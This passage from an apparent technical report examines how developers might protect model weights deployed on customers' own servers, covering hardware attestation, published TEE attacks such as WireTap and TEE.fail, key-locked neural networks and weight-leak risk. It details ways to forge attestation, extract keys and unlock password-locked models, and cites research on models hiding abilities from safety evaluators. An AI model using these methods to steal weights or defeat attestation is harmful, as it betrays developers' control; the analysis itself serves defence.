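where H is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Firmware at version 20 gets a key that the chip has hashed 235 times, and firmware at version 21 gets one hashed 234 times. Anyone with the version 21 key can hash it once more to get the version 20 key, but nobody can run the hash backwards to go from 20 to 21. An attacker who breaks version 20 can therefore forge evidence for version 20 and earlier, and a broker can shut the attacker out by demanding version 21.

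AMD's older chips signed everything with one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware, steal the key through a known flaw, and then forge evidence for any firmware version.

### From a published flaw to a refused key

Patching a broken TCB and letting verifiers tell patched machines from unpatched ones is called TCB recovery. It usually goes like this:

1. Researchers report a flaw to the manufacturer and agree to keep it secret for a while.
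2. The manufacturer corrects the flaw in microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) or in firmware. It passes the fix to the companies that build servers, and they put it in a BIOS update for their customers.
3. The manufacturer raises the security version number, so patched machines produce different evidence.
4. The manufacturer publishes new reference data. A verifier that downloads the data learns that the old version is out of date.
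5. Each verifier decides whether to accept machines on the old version, and for how long.
6. The broker refuses the next key or renewal to machines that the verifier rejects. The model stops on those machines until the customer installs the update.

Intel's part ends at the fourth step. Its *Platform Security Guidance* says that all relevant parties must deploy the updates before attestation can work.

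The second step doesn't happen on the same day for every customer. When AMD fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code in its SEV firmware, it released the fix for EPYC 9005 processors on 10 November 2025 and for the EPYC 7003 series on 2 December, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The fix for some embedded versions came on 30 January 2026. A developer that required every customer to install the fix on 10 November would have cut off those with EPYC 7003 servers 22 days before AMD released theirs.

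The version number also may not show whether a machine has the fix. AMD notes that its update for the EPYC 7003 series left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a broker that compared only that number would treat patched and unpatched machines alike. A verifier has to check a separate marker in the attestation report to tell them apart.

In a 2026 case, Intel's recovery could change only the information that verifiers receive. On 31 March, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform, which includes low-cost Pentium and Celeron processors. Intel (2026) responded on 8 April. The key, which Intel calls the Global Wrapping Key, decrypts the secret that each chip uses for SGX, Intel's older protection technology. CENSUS describes the key as shared by all processors of the same design, so extracting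 it from one chip weakens the others.

Intel said the researcher had used flaws dating back to 2017, which it had already addressed, on a machine without the latest mitigations. It told computer makers to configure their systems correctly and said it would update its attestation service to refer to a revised security advisory for the affected chips, but gave no date for the update. Intel has stopped regular servicing of some of these chips, so their owners probably can't expect further fixes. TDX, the Intel technology that would protect the insurer's VMs, was not affected.

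Earlier, on 26 August 2024, a Positive Technologies researcher claimed to have extracted two of SGX's root keys. Intel (2024) replied three days later with much the same point about outdated and badly configured test machines.

### Rejecting old versions at once or waiting

The fifth step gives the developer an unpleasant choice because fixes can take months to reach customers. After major SGX flaws became public, computer makers took 37 to 329 days to release BIOS updates, and customers then had to install them and reboot.

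Suppose a manufacturer publishes a flaw and its fix on 1 March. The insurer's server maker needs 60 days to prepare a BIOS update, and the insurer tests it for two weeks, so the servers are up to date on 14 May. If the developer rejects the old version immediately and uses the weekly lease from the previous section, the model stops by 10 March and stays off for about 65 days, although the insurer has done nothing wrong. If the developer allows 90 days, the insurer's model keeps running, but every customer has 90 days to exploit the published flaw. An honest customer of the slowest computer maker would have to wait until 24 January of the following year just to receive the update.

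*SoK*, a study by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues usually known as SGX.Fail, looked at how two products dealt with broken trusted hardware: the Secret network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and PowerDVD, a program that plays protected films on a PC. According to the study's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, neither vendor met its security goals despite Intel's repeated patches. Both vendors depended on machines that belonged to other people, as a model developer would.

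The right delay probably depends on the flaw. If the flaw lets the server's administrator read a VM's memory, accepting the old version for one more day may be enough to lose the weights permanently, so the developer has good reason to reject it at once. If the flaw only lets an administrator crash the VM, waiting does the developer almost no harm. The developer can also set different deadlines for different customers, since it knows who they are and which hardware they use.

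Rejecting an old version also does nothing about weights that a customer has already copied. A customer that used the flaw in the first week can keep using its copy, while an honest customer loses access if its server maker is slow to supply the update.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Software attacks on these keys are not new. *SGAxe*, for example, describes one that extracted an SGX attestation key, which let researchers pass off fake protected programs as genuine. A manufacturer can usually respond to such attacks with TCB recovery. Three attacks in 2025 were harder to answer because they exploited the way current server processors encrypt their memory, which a patch can't change.

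Server memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. Intel and AMD encrypt it with a method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An attacker who connects a device between the processor and the memory can look for repeated ciphertext and work out some of the secrets. Intel's SGX for personal computers used a stronger method without this weakness, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger method so that it could protect as much as a terabyte on servers.

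An American team and a European team published their attacks within days of each other, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. The American team's attack, WireTap, recovered an Intel machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The European team's attack, Battering RAM, exposed protected data by making two memory addresses refer to the same physical location. AMD processors now check for this at startup and report the result in their attestation evidence, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). However, Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM avoids this kind of check because the attack begins only after the machine has started.

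The American researchers then extended their work to newer servers with DDR5 memory and called the result TEE.fail. Earlier work had estimated that equipment for watching server memory cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Processors affected | What the attackers obtained |
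|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Probably about $50 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, AMD servers with SEV | Contents of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Intel PCK; on AMD, signing keys inside a confidential VM |

The price for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, gives one range of $50 to $1,000 for both DDR4 attacks, so the lower figure is presumably for Battering RAM.

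The last column differs between Intel and AMD because their signing keys are stored in different places. Intel's attestation software keeps its signing key in the same encrypted memory that these attacks read (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Chuang and colleagues took a PCK from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", which let them sign any evidence they liked. Six months earlier, CENSUS had written that only Intel could access the private part of a PCK. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys of an ordinary encryption program running inside a VM, not the key the chip uses to sign its evidence. That is less useful for deceiving a broker, but the same kind of access might expose a model's key or weights directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by studying encrypted memory.

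#### What the attacks meant for GPU evidence

The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without stealing a key from a GPU. They used forged Intel evidence against dstack, a toolkit for running software in confidential VMs, and presented genuine GPU evidence from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

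The GPU's signature was valid, and its report accurately described that GPU. But the verifier relies on the VM's approved software to confirm that the GPU is attached to that VM, and an attacker with a stolen Intel key can falsely claim that this software is running. The same attack could deceive a broker for the insurer's model. The researchers demonstrated the attack on dstack, so a design that ties the processor and GPU together more strictly might resist it for longer.

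#### How the manufacturers replied

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change how its processors encrypt memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October, says the new research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chutes, a company that runs GPU servers, says in *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that NVIDIA likewise treats a device attached to the connections between GPUs as out of scope. This fits NVIDIA's own design for customers' premises, which excludes physical attacks.

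These replies are consistent with years of the manufacturers' technical documentation, but some companies that use the technology have been less careful. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks" and notes that some Microsoft marketing discusses the protections at length without mentioning the exclusion. A developer that relied on such descriptions when deciding to ship its weights would have overestimated its protection.

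### A software attack in 2026

In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that someone who controls the software of an AMD EPYC Milan server (the 7003 series) can extract the chip's root seed without opening the machine. All the version keys come from that seed, so whoever has it can forge evidence for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Raising the required version number, the normal response to a stolen key, therefore doesn't stop forgeries made with that chip's seed.

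The attack has two parts. The first runs unauthorized code on the small processor that manages AMD's protections. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on newer firmware. The second part extracts the seed. Shen and Qin reported it to AMD on 8 April, and AMD answered on 29 April that it saw no need for action because the second part depends on the first.

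AMD's answer is reasonable only if the firmware always stays up to date. But the insurer's administrators decide which firmware their servers load, and Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can go back to an old version. AMD designed the version keys so that going back wouldn't help. However, a customer needs the old firmware only long enough to get the seed, and evidence forged with the seed afterwards would show a fully patched machine.

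The safest response for a developer is to stop releasing keys to Milan servers, even if their evidence is perfect. This would be expensive for customers who bought those servers, and it might be excessive for a cheap model. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so their attack isn't evidence that AMD's newer chips have the same flaw, but newer chips have had other flaws. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor could corrupt data in a VM on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors, although corrupting data is less useful than reading it for stealing weights.

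### When the customer owns the machine

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume that someone trustworthy guards the server. A cloud company usually fits that assumption, because it would lose its business if customers caught it opening servers to steal their secrets. When customers host a model themselves, they guard the server, and they are also the party the developer needs protection from.

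The $1,000 of equipment costs far less than the insurer's servers, let alone a commercial model, and the attack has to succeed only once, on any one of the four machines.

Legal risk already deters most firms from bypassing a license. The insurer would also need people with the right skills and might damage an expensive server. But published attacks tend to become easier once others have refined them, and a government agency or a large company could hire people with those skills.

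The theft could even happen before the customer receives the model. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, a user called Elod pointed out that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before a company installs the chip, for example if the company buys it second-hand, and use the key later. Elod asked how to restore trust in a machine after such a theft and whether inspecting the machine and then locking it away would be enough. As of November 2025, nobody had replied.

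Once the developer revokes the insurer's access, the broker refuses the insurer's machines whatever their evidence shows. An attack that relies on forged evidence therefore has to happen before the revocation, when the developer has no particular reason to be suspicious. A VM that already holds the weights when access is revoked stays exposed until its lease ends.

### Why revoking certificates reaches so few keys

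If somebody steals a chip's key, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers that check the revocation list then reject everything signed with that key, even if the signature is valid. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* notes that Intel signs the PCK partly to make this possible.

But the manufacturer first has to know which key was stolen, and forged evidence doesn't reveal that. When SlySoft used its spare player key, the film studios could at least see that its program was opening new discs. If an insurer secretly copied a model for its own use, the developer would see no such sign.

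Sakurai notes that a developer who discovers the theft would still have to report it to the manufacturer, which may take time to act. The revocation takes longer to reach an air-gapped site, because the verifier there uses a stored copy of the manufacturer's data and can't detect the revocation until someone brings in a new copy.

A manufacturer could in theory revoke every chip vulnerable to a physical attack, without knowing which keys are stolen. For TEE.fail, that would include several generations of Intel's server processors, nearly all of whose owners have done nothing wrong. Issuing new keys wouldn't solve the problem either. Intel's attestation keys change with every TCB update, according to Sakurai, so an old stolen key can lose its value. But Chuang and colleagues extracted theirs from a fully updated machine, and a customer with the same equipment could extract the new key too.

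### What the key broker can still do

If the broker accepts only the insurer's four registered processors, it will reject a key stolen from a second-hand chip, because Intel's or AMD's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, registers processors with certificates that an organization issues for its own machines. The organization also keeps its own revocation list, so it can revoke a machine without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype.

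Who signs the list matters more than how fast it is. Intel proposes a similar system, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes as a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. This reassures someone renting a server from a known cloud company. For the insurer's model, it would prove only that the machine belongs to the insurer, whom the developer is worried about. AMD lets registered cloud providers replace the chip's own signing key with one that identifies the provider, but Sakurai doubts that AMD would offer this to other organizations.

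The broker can also limit how often it releases the key. Four servers that reboot once a month need about four releases a month, so a fifth might justify a phone call. With leases, the broker can also allow each processor only one active VM. If the genuine VM on server 2 is still renewing its lease, a second request claiming to come from server 2 must be wrong. The insurer could get around this by shutting down server 2 and sending the forged request in its place, which would look like an ordinary restart, and one release is enough to copy the weights. The limit is therefore more useful against an outsider with a stolen key than against the insurer itself.

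Location checks are a third option, and Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects began moving to them after TEE.fail. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking a confidential VM to a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, which shows that the VM is in that provider's data center. Sakurai reports that getting evidence from this chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which is negligible at startup, and warns that the chip has its own security flaws. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to visit a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry. Either approach could show that a server is in the insurer's building, but not whether the insurer has opened the server's case.

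| Measure | Key stolen from a chip elsewhere | Customer attacking its own server |
|---|---|---|
| List of registered processors | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Limit on key releases | May reveal it | May reveal a careless attempt |
| Check on location | Stops it if the verifier requires the right site | Doesn't stop it |
| Independent company guards the registered servers | Stops it | Stops it while the guard keeps the customer out |

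The measure in the last row is the only one that deals with the insurer directly. The insurer could put its servers in a data center run by another company, which would agree not to let anyone open them without the developer's consent. The developer would register the processors before the insurer's staff had touched them, since a key stolen earlier would still work. The insurer would still own its hardware and keep its data from the developer, which might satisfy some regulators. But customers who want the model in their own building, as air-gapped ones often do, would lose much of what they wanted from self-hosting. The developer could ask these customers for sealed cases, cameras or surprise inspections, but all of these depend on the customer continuing to let somebody in.

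## Building the key into the network itself

A customer that copies the weights out of a broken TEE can run them anywhere, and no lease or key broker can prevent this. Researchers have therefore worked on key-locked networks, which are neural networks that their owner trains or alters so that they perform poorly without a secret key. If the insurer copied such a network, the copy would run on any suitable machine, but it would misread the claims without the key.

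A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A key can interfere with the sums, the weights or the input.

### Keys that flip signs

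Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed the scheme that much of the later work builds on or attacks. They called it Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). It gives some of the neurons a secret key bit K, which is 0 or 1. Such a neuron computes

z = (−1)^K (w·x + b)

before it applies ReLU, where x is the input, w the weights and b the bias. A key bit of 1 reverses the sign of the sum.

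For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 computes a sum of 2 from the inputs 1 and 1. If the correct key bit is 0, the neuron passes on 2. Someone who wrongly guesses 1 flips the sum to −2, which ReLU turns into 0. With enough wrong bits, the errors spread through the later layers and the answers become worthless.

The owner chooses the key before training, so the weights adapt to it. The owner can then publish the weights and give only authorized customers a chip that contains the key. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, running the network without the key lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17%. They also reported that the protection withstood fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

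Ordinary encryption has to restore the weights before the processor can use them, whereas HPNN leaves them wrong in memory and the chip corrects each sum as it computes it. On an ordinary GPU, however, software would have to apply the flips, so the key would pass through memory that an attacker might be able to read.

### Scrambled and missing weights

A key can also determine a random reordering of the weights. With one key, the weights 0.2, −1.5 and 0.7 might become 0.7, 0.2 and −1.5, and only someone with the same key could put them back in order. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests this on ResNet18, an image classifier with more than ten million weights. Ten million weights have far more orderings than there are possible keys, so an attacker would try the keys rather than the orderings.

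They also encrypted the weights with AES, a standard cipher. An attacker who guesses keys can easily recognize the right one, because trained weights cluster around zero and wrongly decrypted ones spread evenly. Clifford and colleagues removed this clue by converting each weight X before encryption into

Y = ½ [1 + erf((X − μ) / (σ√2))],

where μ is the average weight, σ the standard deviation and erf a standard function from statistics. Y is the share of weights that would be smaller than X if the weights followed a bell curve. An average weight becomes 0.5, and a weight one standard deviation above the average becomes 0.84. The converted weights spread evenly, so every wrong key produces plausible weights when the attacker reverses the conversion. The attacker then has to run the model on test questions for each guess. In practice a few extreme weights broke the formula, so they used a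 table of the network's actual weights instead.

Both methods restore the weights when the model loads, so neither protects against somebody who copies memory while the model runs.

A third method takes some of the weights away. The key is then a list of positions and values,

κ = {(i, θ_i) : i ∈ S},

where S is the set of removed positions and θ_i the original weight at position i. The owner sets those weights to zero in the copy that it hands out, and an authorized machine writes them back. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use this method in a system called AdaLoc. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and removes the top 5%. For the insurer's 140-gigabyte model, the key would take up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 32 bytes for an encryption key.

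### Keys in the input

The owner can also train the network to expect disguised inputs instead of altering its weights after training. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) divided images into blocks and used a secret key to shuffle the pixels, invert some of them or encrypt them. With the right key, classifiers trained on the disguised images performed about as well as unprotected ones. But each new key requires another training run, as Wang and colleagues point out.

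For a language model, the key can be a password in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models from two sets of training examples:

{(x, y) : y from a weak model} and {(password + x + password, y) : y from a strong model}.

The model gives a good answer when the password appears before and after the prompt, and answers like a much weaker model when the password is missing. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt included the password.

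Researchers built password-locked models to test whether a safety evaluator would discover an ability that a model was hiding, so they needed models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They weren't interested in licensing, but their results still show how well a password would work as a lock.

### Networks tied to one machine

A hardware-bound network gets its key from the customer's machine. The key is often derived from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a quirk of manufacturing that differs between chips of the same design. For example, when a memory chip powers on, tiny differences make each cell settle at 0 or 1, in a pattern that stays roughly the same each time. *RBNN* (2021) uses this pattern to lock small networks to cheap devices that have no secure place to store a key. *Older and Wiser* (2024) proposes chips whose transistors have aged in a particular way, and networks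 that work properly only on those chips. SCCH's *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) describes encrypting the model that controls a production machine with keys from that machine, so that nobody can run the model on a clone of the machine.

Some of these keys are weak. Clifford and colleagues counted the clock cycles a GPU needs for a series of additions. The count gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. If loading and testing the insurer's model took one minute per guess, one machine could try them all in about two years and a hundred machines in about a week. An attacker could also get the key by buying a GPU of the right type, since the count was the same for NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000. A memory pattern is much harder to guess and can identify a single chip.

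Clifford and colleagues also built "soft" locks, which make the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Some AI chips can skip weights that are zero, and others can't. The training formula for one lock is

loss = L(p₁) + λ (ε − L(p₂))²,

where L(p) is the network's error when a share p of its weights is zero. Training lowers the error at the authorized share p₁ and pushes the error at the unauthorized share p₂ toward a high target ε, while λ sets how much the second part counts. A locked ResNet18 classified 93% of images correctly in the authorized form and about 10% in the other, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. An unauthorized machine can imitate the right hardware in software, but in a test with OPT-2.7B, a small language model, this roughly halved the speed. A customer that refused to give up the model would probably accept half speed.

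The insurer already owns the authorized machine. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to that machine, and they write that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own. A hardware lock can stop a thief who takes the files, but it can't stop the insurer from running the model on its own four servers.

### A lock that survives updates

Companies often retrain a model for a new task after deploying it, and this can undo a lock. Wang and colleagues used each of three earlier methods to lock a network that recognized handwritten digits, then retrained it on other kinds of images. The retrained networks still reached 76 to 93% accuracy without the key.

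AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the weights in the key. A developer could then update the insurer's model by sending 7 gigabytes instead of 140. Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on classifiers for images and short texts. The table gives their results for ResNet-152, an image classifier, after updates for three new tasks. The attack was an attempt to restore the locked network's accuracy by fine-tuning it on up to 20% of the training data.

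| New task | With the key | Without the key | After the attack, at worst | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 types) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 categories) | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 categories) | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% | 1% |

The lock also worked on BERT, a language model. When BERT sorted news articles into four groups, removing the key lowered its accuracy from 87.2% to 25.3%. But confining updates to the key sometimes reduced performance for authorized users. DeBERTa, another language model, scored 66.2% on classifying tweets by sentiment with AdaLoc, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

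Wang and colleagues support the lock with a theorem. If a share α of the weights in each of L layers is missing, the main term in their upper bound on how much the outputs vary shrinks to at most (1 − α)^L of its original size. With α = 5%, that is 0.04% for 152 layers but 54% for 12 layers. Outputs that vary half as much can still rank the possible answers correctly, so for shallow networks the evidence that the lock works comes from the experiments.

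The experiments tested only fine-tuning attacks. For other attacks, the paper relies on the analysis of an earlier lock, and it does not study attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. The experiments also included no models that write text. The paper suggests that such models may spread their abilities more widely across the weights, which could make the set of key weights less stable.

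### What a little training gets back

Hidden abilities were much easier to recover from password-locked models. For tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning on a single good example. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one part of a task also restored performance on other parts, and fine-tuning could unlock abilities behind a different password.

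A revoked customer would be better placed to recover the model's accuracy than the researchers were. In their main tests, the examples came from other sources, such as GPT-4. When they used the strong model's own answers instead, accuracy always came back almost completely. An insurer that had used the model for a year would have hundreds of thousands of such answers in its claims archive.

The two results probably differ because of what the locked copy contains. A password-locked model still has all its abilities, and training only has to bring them out. AdaLoc's locked copy lacks the largest weights, so training has to replace them. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks and the amount of training differ. The sign-flipping networks lack only the key bits, which suggests someone could try to find those bits directly.

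Most of this evidence comes from small models that classify small photos, and it may not carry over to the insurer's 70-billion-parameter model, which reads claims and has several thousand times as many weights as ResNet18. The only test on language models with several billion parameters is the password experiment, in which the lock failed. Greenblatt and colleagues weren't trying to build a strong lock, so a method designed to resist fine-tuning might hold up better.

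### Whether an attacker can work out the key

In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested HPNN against an attacker much like the insurer. The attacker has the published weights and a working device, and can send the device any input and see the output, but can't read the key in the chip. The researchers recovered every bit of the key in all twelve tests, using one workstation with one GPU. The table gives the result for the longest key on each type of network.

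| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the key | Average accuracy with random wrong keys | Questions to the device | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for digits | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, for digits | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet, for photos | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, for photos | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

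For the two larger networks, the lock gave little protection even before the attack, since random wrong keys lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A random key gets about half its bits wrong, and flipping a hundred or so neurons in a large network apparently changes little. Chakraborty and colleagues found far larger losses, possibly because their keys covered a larger share of the neurons. With a longer key, wrong keys would probably reduce accuracy more, but this would not necessarily stop the attack, which needed more questions as keys grew but still finished.

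A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, too many to try for either AES or HPNN. With AES, a key with one wrong bit produces noise that doesn't show which bit is wrong. A wrong bit in HPNN affects one neuron, and an attacker can tell from the device's answers whether that neuron's bit is right. The attacker can therefore work out the bits one at a time or in small groups, and 444 queries were enough to recover 128 bits. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers have publicly tried to break it for more than two decades without practical success. No key-locked network has had as much scrutiny, and HPNN was broken within four years of its publication.

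Li and colleagues argue that their method extends to the variants of HPNN they could foresee. They suggest building the key into the arithmetic units of AI chips, where each bit would affect many more calculations, but leave that to future research. Their attack relies on ReLU, and many current language models use smoother functions, so it wouldn't work on them unchanged. It also needs the device's full numerical output, which a vendor can hide. These obstacles would slow an attacker, but they are a much weaker basis for trust than AES's record of withstanding attacks.

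### Permission for every answer

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, define what an ideal lock of this kind would do. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model and run it locally, but each answer would require the owner's permission. To ask about a claim x, the insurer's machine would compute a short code h(x) from it and send the code to the developer. The developer would return a permission token

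p_x = σ(h(x), k),

where k is the developer's secret key and σ the method of making tokens. The token works only for that claim.

If M is the original model and M′ the locked one, d measures how far apart two answers are. The definition requires

d(M′(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility with a valid token, and d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust with any other,

with ε_robust larger than ε_utility. The locked model may also take at most 1 + ε_overhead times as much computation as the original, so a value of 0.1 allows 10% more.

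Such a lock would work very well for revocation, because the model would fail on the next claim once the developer stopped sending tokens. The insurer couldn't stockpile tokens, because it doesn't know next month's claims. The developer would see only codes, so the claims would stay private as long as nobody could work them out from the codes. But an air-gapped customer would need a courier to fetch tokens for each batch of work, and any loss of connection would stop an honest customer from using the model.

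It is hard to build. If a program checks the token and then runs the model, the customer can remove the check and keep the model, just as with a license check. Cheng and colleagues prove that a secure version exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, given two programs with the same behavior, nobody can tell which one a rewritten program came from. Known methods are far too slow for a language model, and Cheng and colleagues expect the full goal to take years of research.

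They also prove that no such lock can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, because the answers reveal what the model does. A customer can probably train a substitute with an average squared error of at most ε once it has about

N = C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

permitted answers. Here d stands for the complexity of the set of models that the customer considers, δ for the chance of failure and C for a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The developer would have to limit how many answers it permits, although the formula gives no usable number for a real language model.

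The version they built, OML 1.0, relies on financial penalties and on fingerprints, hidden traits by which an owner can later recognize its model. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security". It doesn't block unauthorized answers, so a customer who refuses to comply can keep running the model.

### Withdrawing a key, and what a TEE still has to do

Even an unbreakable lock wouldn't let the developer revoke access. Once the insurer knows an HPNN key, it can build the flipped signs into the weights and obtain an ordinary network that needs no key. With AdaLoc's key, it can write the missing weights back and save the result. If the lock uses a password, the insurer can keep entering it.

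AdaLoc's updates leave most of the network unchanged, so an old key still opens the old version after the developer has issued a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the key with each update so that an exposed key can't open later versions, roughly as the film industry did with new discs. They leave rules for revoking keys to future work.

Shared keys make it hard to cut off a single customer. HPNN trains the network around one key, so a developer with thirty licensees would have to train thirty networks or give everyone the same key. AdaLoc needs no extra training, but its key consists of the model's real weights, which are the same for every customer.

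To revoke access, the developer therefore has to keep the key hidden from the customer and make it expire. In practice, the key would sit in a TEE under a lease, and the lease agent would erase it when the lease ran out. The lock would add something to the TEE only in certain situations:

| What the attacker gets | Encrypted weights and a TEE | What a lock adds |
|---|---|---|
| Files from a disk or backup | Useless without the key | Nothing |
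| Weights from unprotected GPU memory | A working model | The copy lacks the key |
| Contents of the TEE, or a key released on forged evidence | A working model | Nothing, if the lock's key is there too |

The middle row matters most for customers whose GPUs have no confidential mode. The developer could keep the key and a small part of the calculation in the processor's TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. Wang and colleagues take this approach. Other researchers have used it with TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, where protected programs typically have only about 10 megabytes of memory.

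A small secret might also fit into better-protected memory. The stronger encryption that Intel used on personal computers covered at most 512 megabytes. If the key were 5% of the weights, the key to a model of about 10 gigabytes would fit, but the key to the insurer's model would not.

Splitting the model would slow it down, because the processor and the GPU would have to exchange intermediate results for every word fragment. The insurer could also watch what goes into and comes out of the protected part, which reveals far more about the hidden weights than finished answers do. Li and colleagues recovered a complete key from a device's outputs alone.

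## Why one extracted copy can defeat revocation everywhere

Suppose the insurer is one of many customers, and the model's developer has delivered the same model to 200 installations, each with its own key and lease. If somebody at one of them extracts the weights, the copy needs no key and has no lease. Sending the 140-gigabyte file over a gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes. Even if the developer revokes all 200 installations, the copy will still work.

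The developer has to protect every installation for as long as the model matters, including those at sites it never visits. An attacker can choose the weakest installation, try repeatedly, and needs to succeed only once. People who cracked the copy protection on games and films had the same advantage.

### The chance of at least one extraction

Let p be the chance that somebody extracts the weights from a given installation within a year, and n the number of installations. If the installations are independent, the chance that all of them hold is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one extraction is

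1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 200 installations and a p of 0.5%, the chance of at least one extraction in a year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Over three years it rises to 95%. For the insurer's four servers alone, the chance would be about 2% a year. To keep the risk for 200 installations down to 5% a year, the developer would need a p of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

Nobody has measured p for self-hosted models, so these figures only show how quickly a small risk adds up. The formula also assumes that installations are independent, but they run the same VM image on a few types of processor, so one flaw could expose most of them.

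Suppose p is 0.1% in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year somebody publishes a serious flaw and p rises to 4.1%. The average is still 0.5%. The chance of at least one extraction is 18% in an ordinary year and almost 100% in the bad one, which averages 26% rather than 63%. Shared weaknesses therefore make a year with any extractions less likely than the formula predicts, but in the bad year the developer should expect about eight extractions instead of one. It might still prevent some of them by refusing renewals as soon as it learns of the flaw.

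Customers also differ in motive and skill. Suppose 190 installations have a p of 0.1% and the other ten, run by customers with more reason and ability to steal the model, have 8.1%. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of a leak is about 64%, almost the same as before. But if the developer refuses to supply those ten, the chance falls to 17%. Choosing customers carefully could therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in the technology would, although a developer can't always tell which customers are risky.

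### How weights have leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights, The Verge reported. The link used BitTorrent, which has users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the source of the leak was most likely someone with early access.

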